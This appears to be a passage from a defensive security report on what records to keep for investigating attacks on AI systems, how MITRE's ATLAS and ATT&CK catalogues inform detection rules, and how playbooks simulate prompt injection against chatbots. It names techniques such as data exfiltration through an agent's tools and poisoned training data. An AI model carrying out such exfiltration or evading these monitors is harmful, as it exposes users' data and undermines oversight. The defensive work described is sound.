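| Account, time and payment details | Connecting the accounts in a copying campaign | Personal data |
| User's request and the text an agent read | Comparing an action with the task | Passwords and business secrets |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | Reconstructing what an agent did or tried to do | Secrets in the calls |
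| Source of each training example | Removing poisoned data | Long storage |

The marketplace could keep different kinds of data for different lengths of time. Its 10 million photographs a day take up 20 terabytes. Storing 50 fingerprints of 32 bytes for each photograph would take only 16 gigabytes a day, or about 6 terabytes a year, and scores and version numbers would take even less. It could keep full photographs for a week, and longer for those that scored near the threshold or came from suspicious accounts.

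An investigator who has only fingerprints can tell that someone uploaded 800 similar photographs, but not what they showed. Storing only inputs the model was unsure about, like the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues searched, would lose the evidence of attacks that made the model confident in a wrong answer. Keeping a small random sample of accepted inputs as well would preserve some of that evidence.

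Text from agents takes up much less space than photographs, so privacy is usually a bigger problem than storage space. Removing secrets before storing the text reduces the damage from a leak, but it may also remove information an investigator needs.

### What MITRE's catalogues add to detection rules

MITRE's two catalogues can help a security team decide which attacks to write rules for and which records those rules need. ATLAS, the catalogue for AI systems, grades techniques by maturity. Its October 2025 update added some that concern agents, including "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which means stealing data through an agent's tools. A rule for this technique could raise an alarm when an agent reads an outside web page and then tries to send data to an address the user never mentioned.

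The ATLAS data file is machine-readable, and MITRE links its broad categories to the corresponding ones in ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attacks. A team can therefore show an attack on a chatbot and the theft of a password in the same overview. The links need maintenance because the categories can change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", so teams had to update any rules sorted under the old name. ATLAS still had a "Defense Evasion" category in July.

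ATT&CK has also become more specific about detection. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025), the October 2025 release introduced "detection strategies", which are general approaches to finding a technique, and "analytics", which apply to particular platforms. The October 2026 release has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company systems.

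MITRE describes the new AI techniques in that release as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". ATT&CK's earlier AI entries mainly cover attackers who use AI as a tool. An unofficial summary by Hermes Codex lists two from April 2026: "Query Public AI Services", which covers researching a target with a chatbot, and "Generate Content", which covers producing text or video for phishing. A rule for AI-written phishing emails will not detect an altered photograph or a copied model, so a team that runs its own models also needs ATLAS.

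Teams also need a way to test their rules. MITRE (2026) has developed playbooks that imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The accompanying code lets a team choose which model to attack, and MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating intrusions. Running a playbook can reveal that a tool call never reached the log or that an alarm went to the wrong person. The attacks are prepared in advance, though, so a rule that detects them may still miss an attacker who adapts to it. The team also has to run each rule on its normal traffic to find out how many false alarms the rule will raise.
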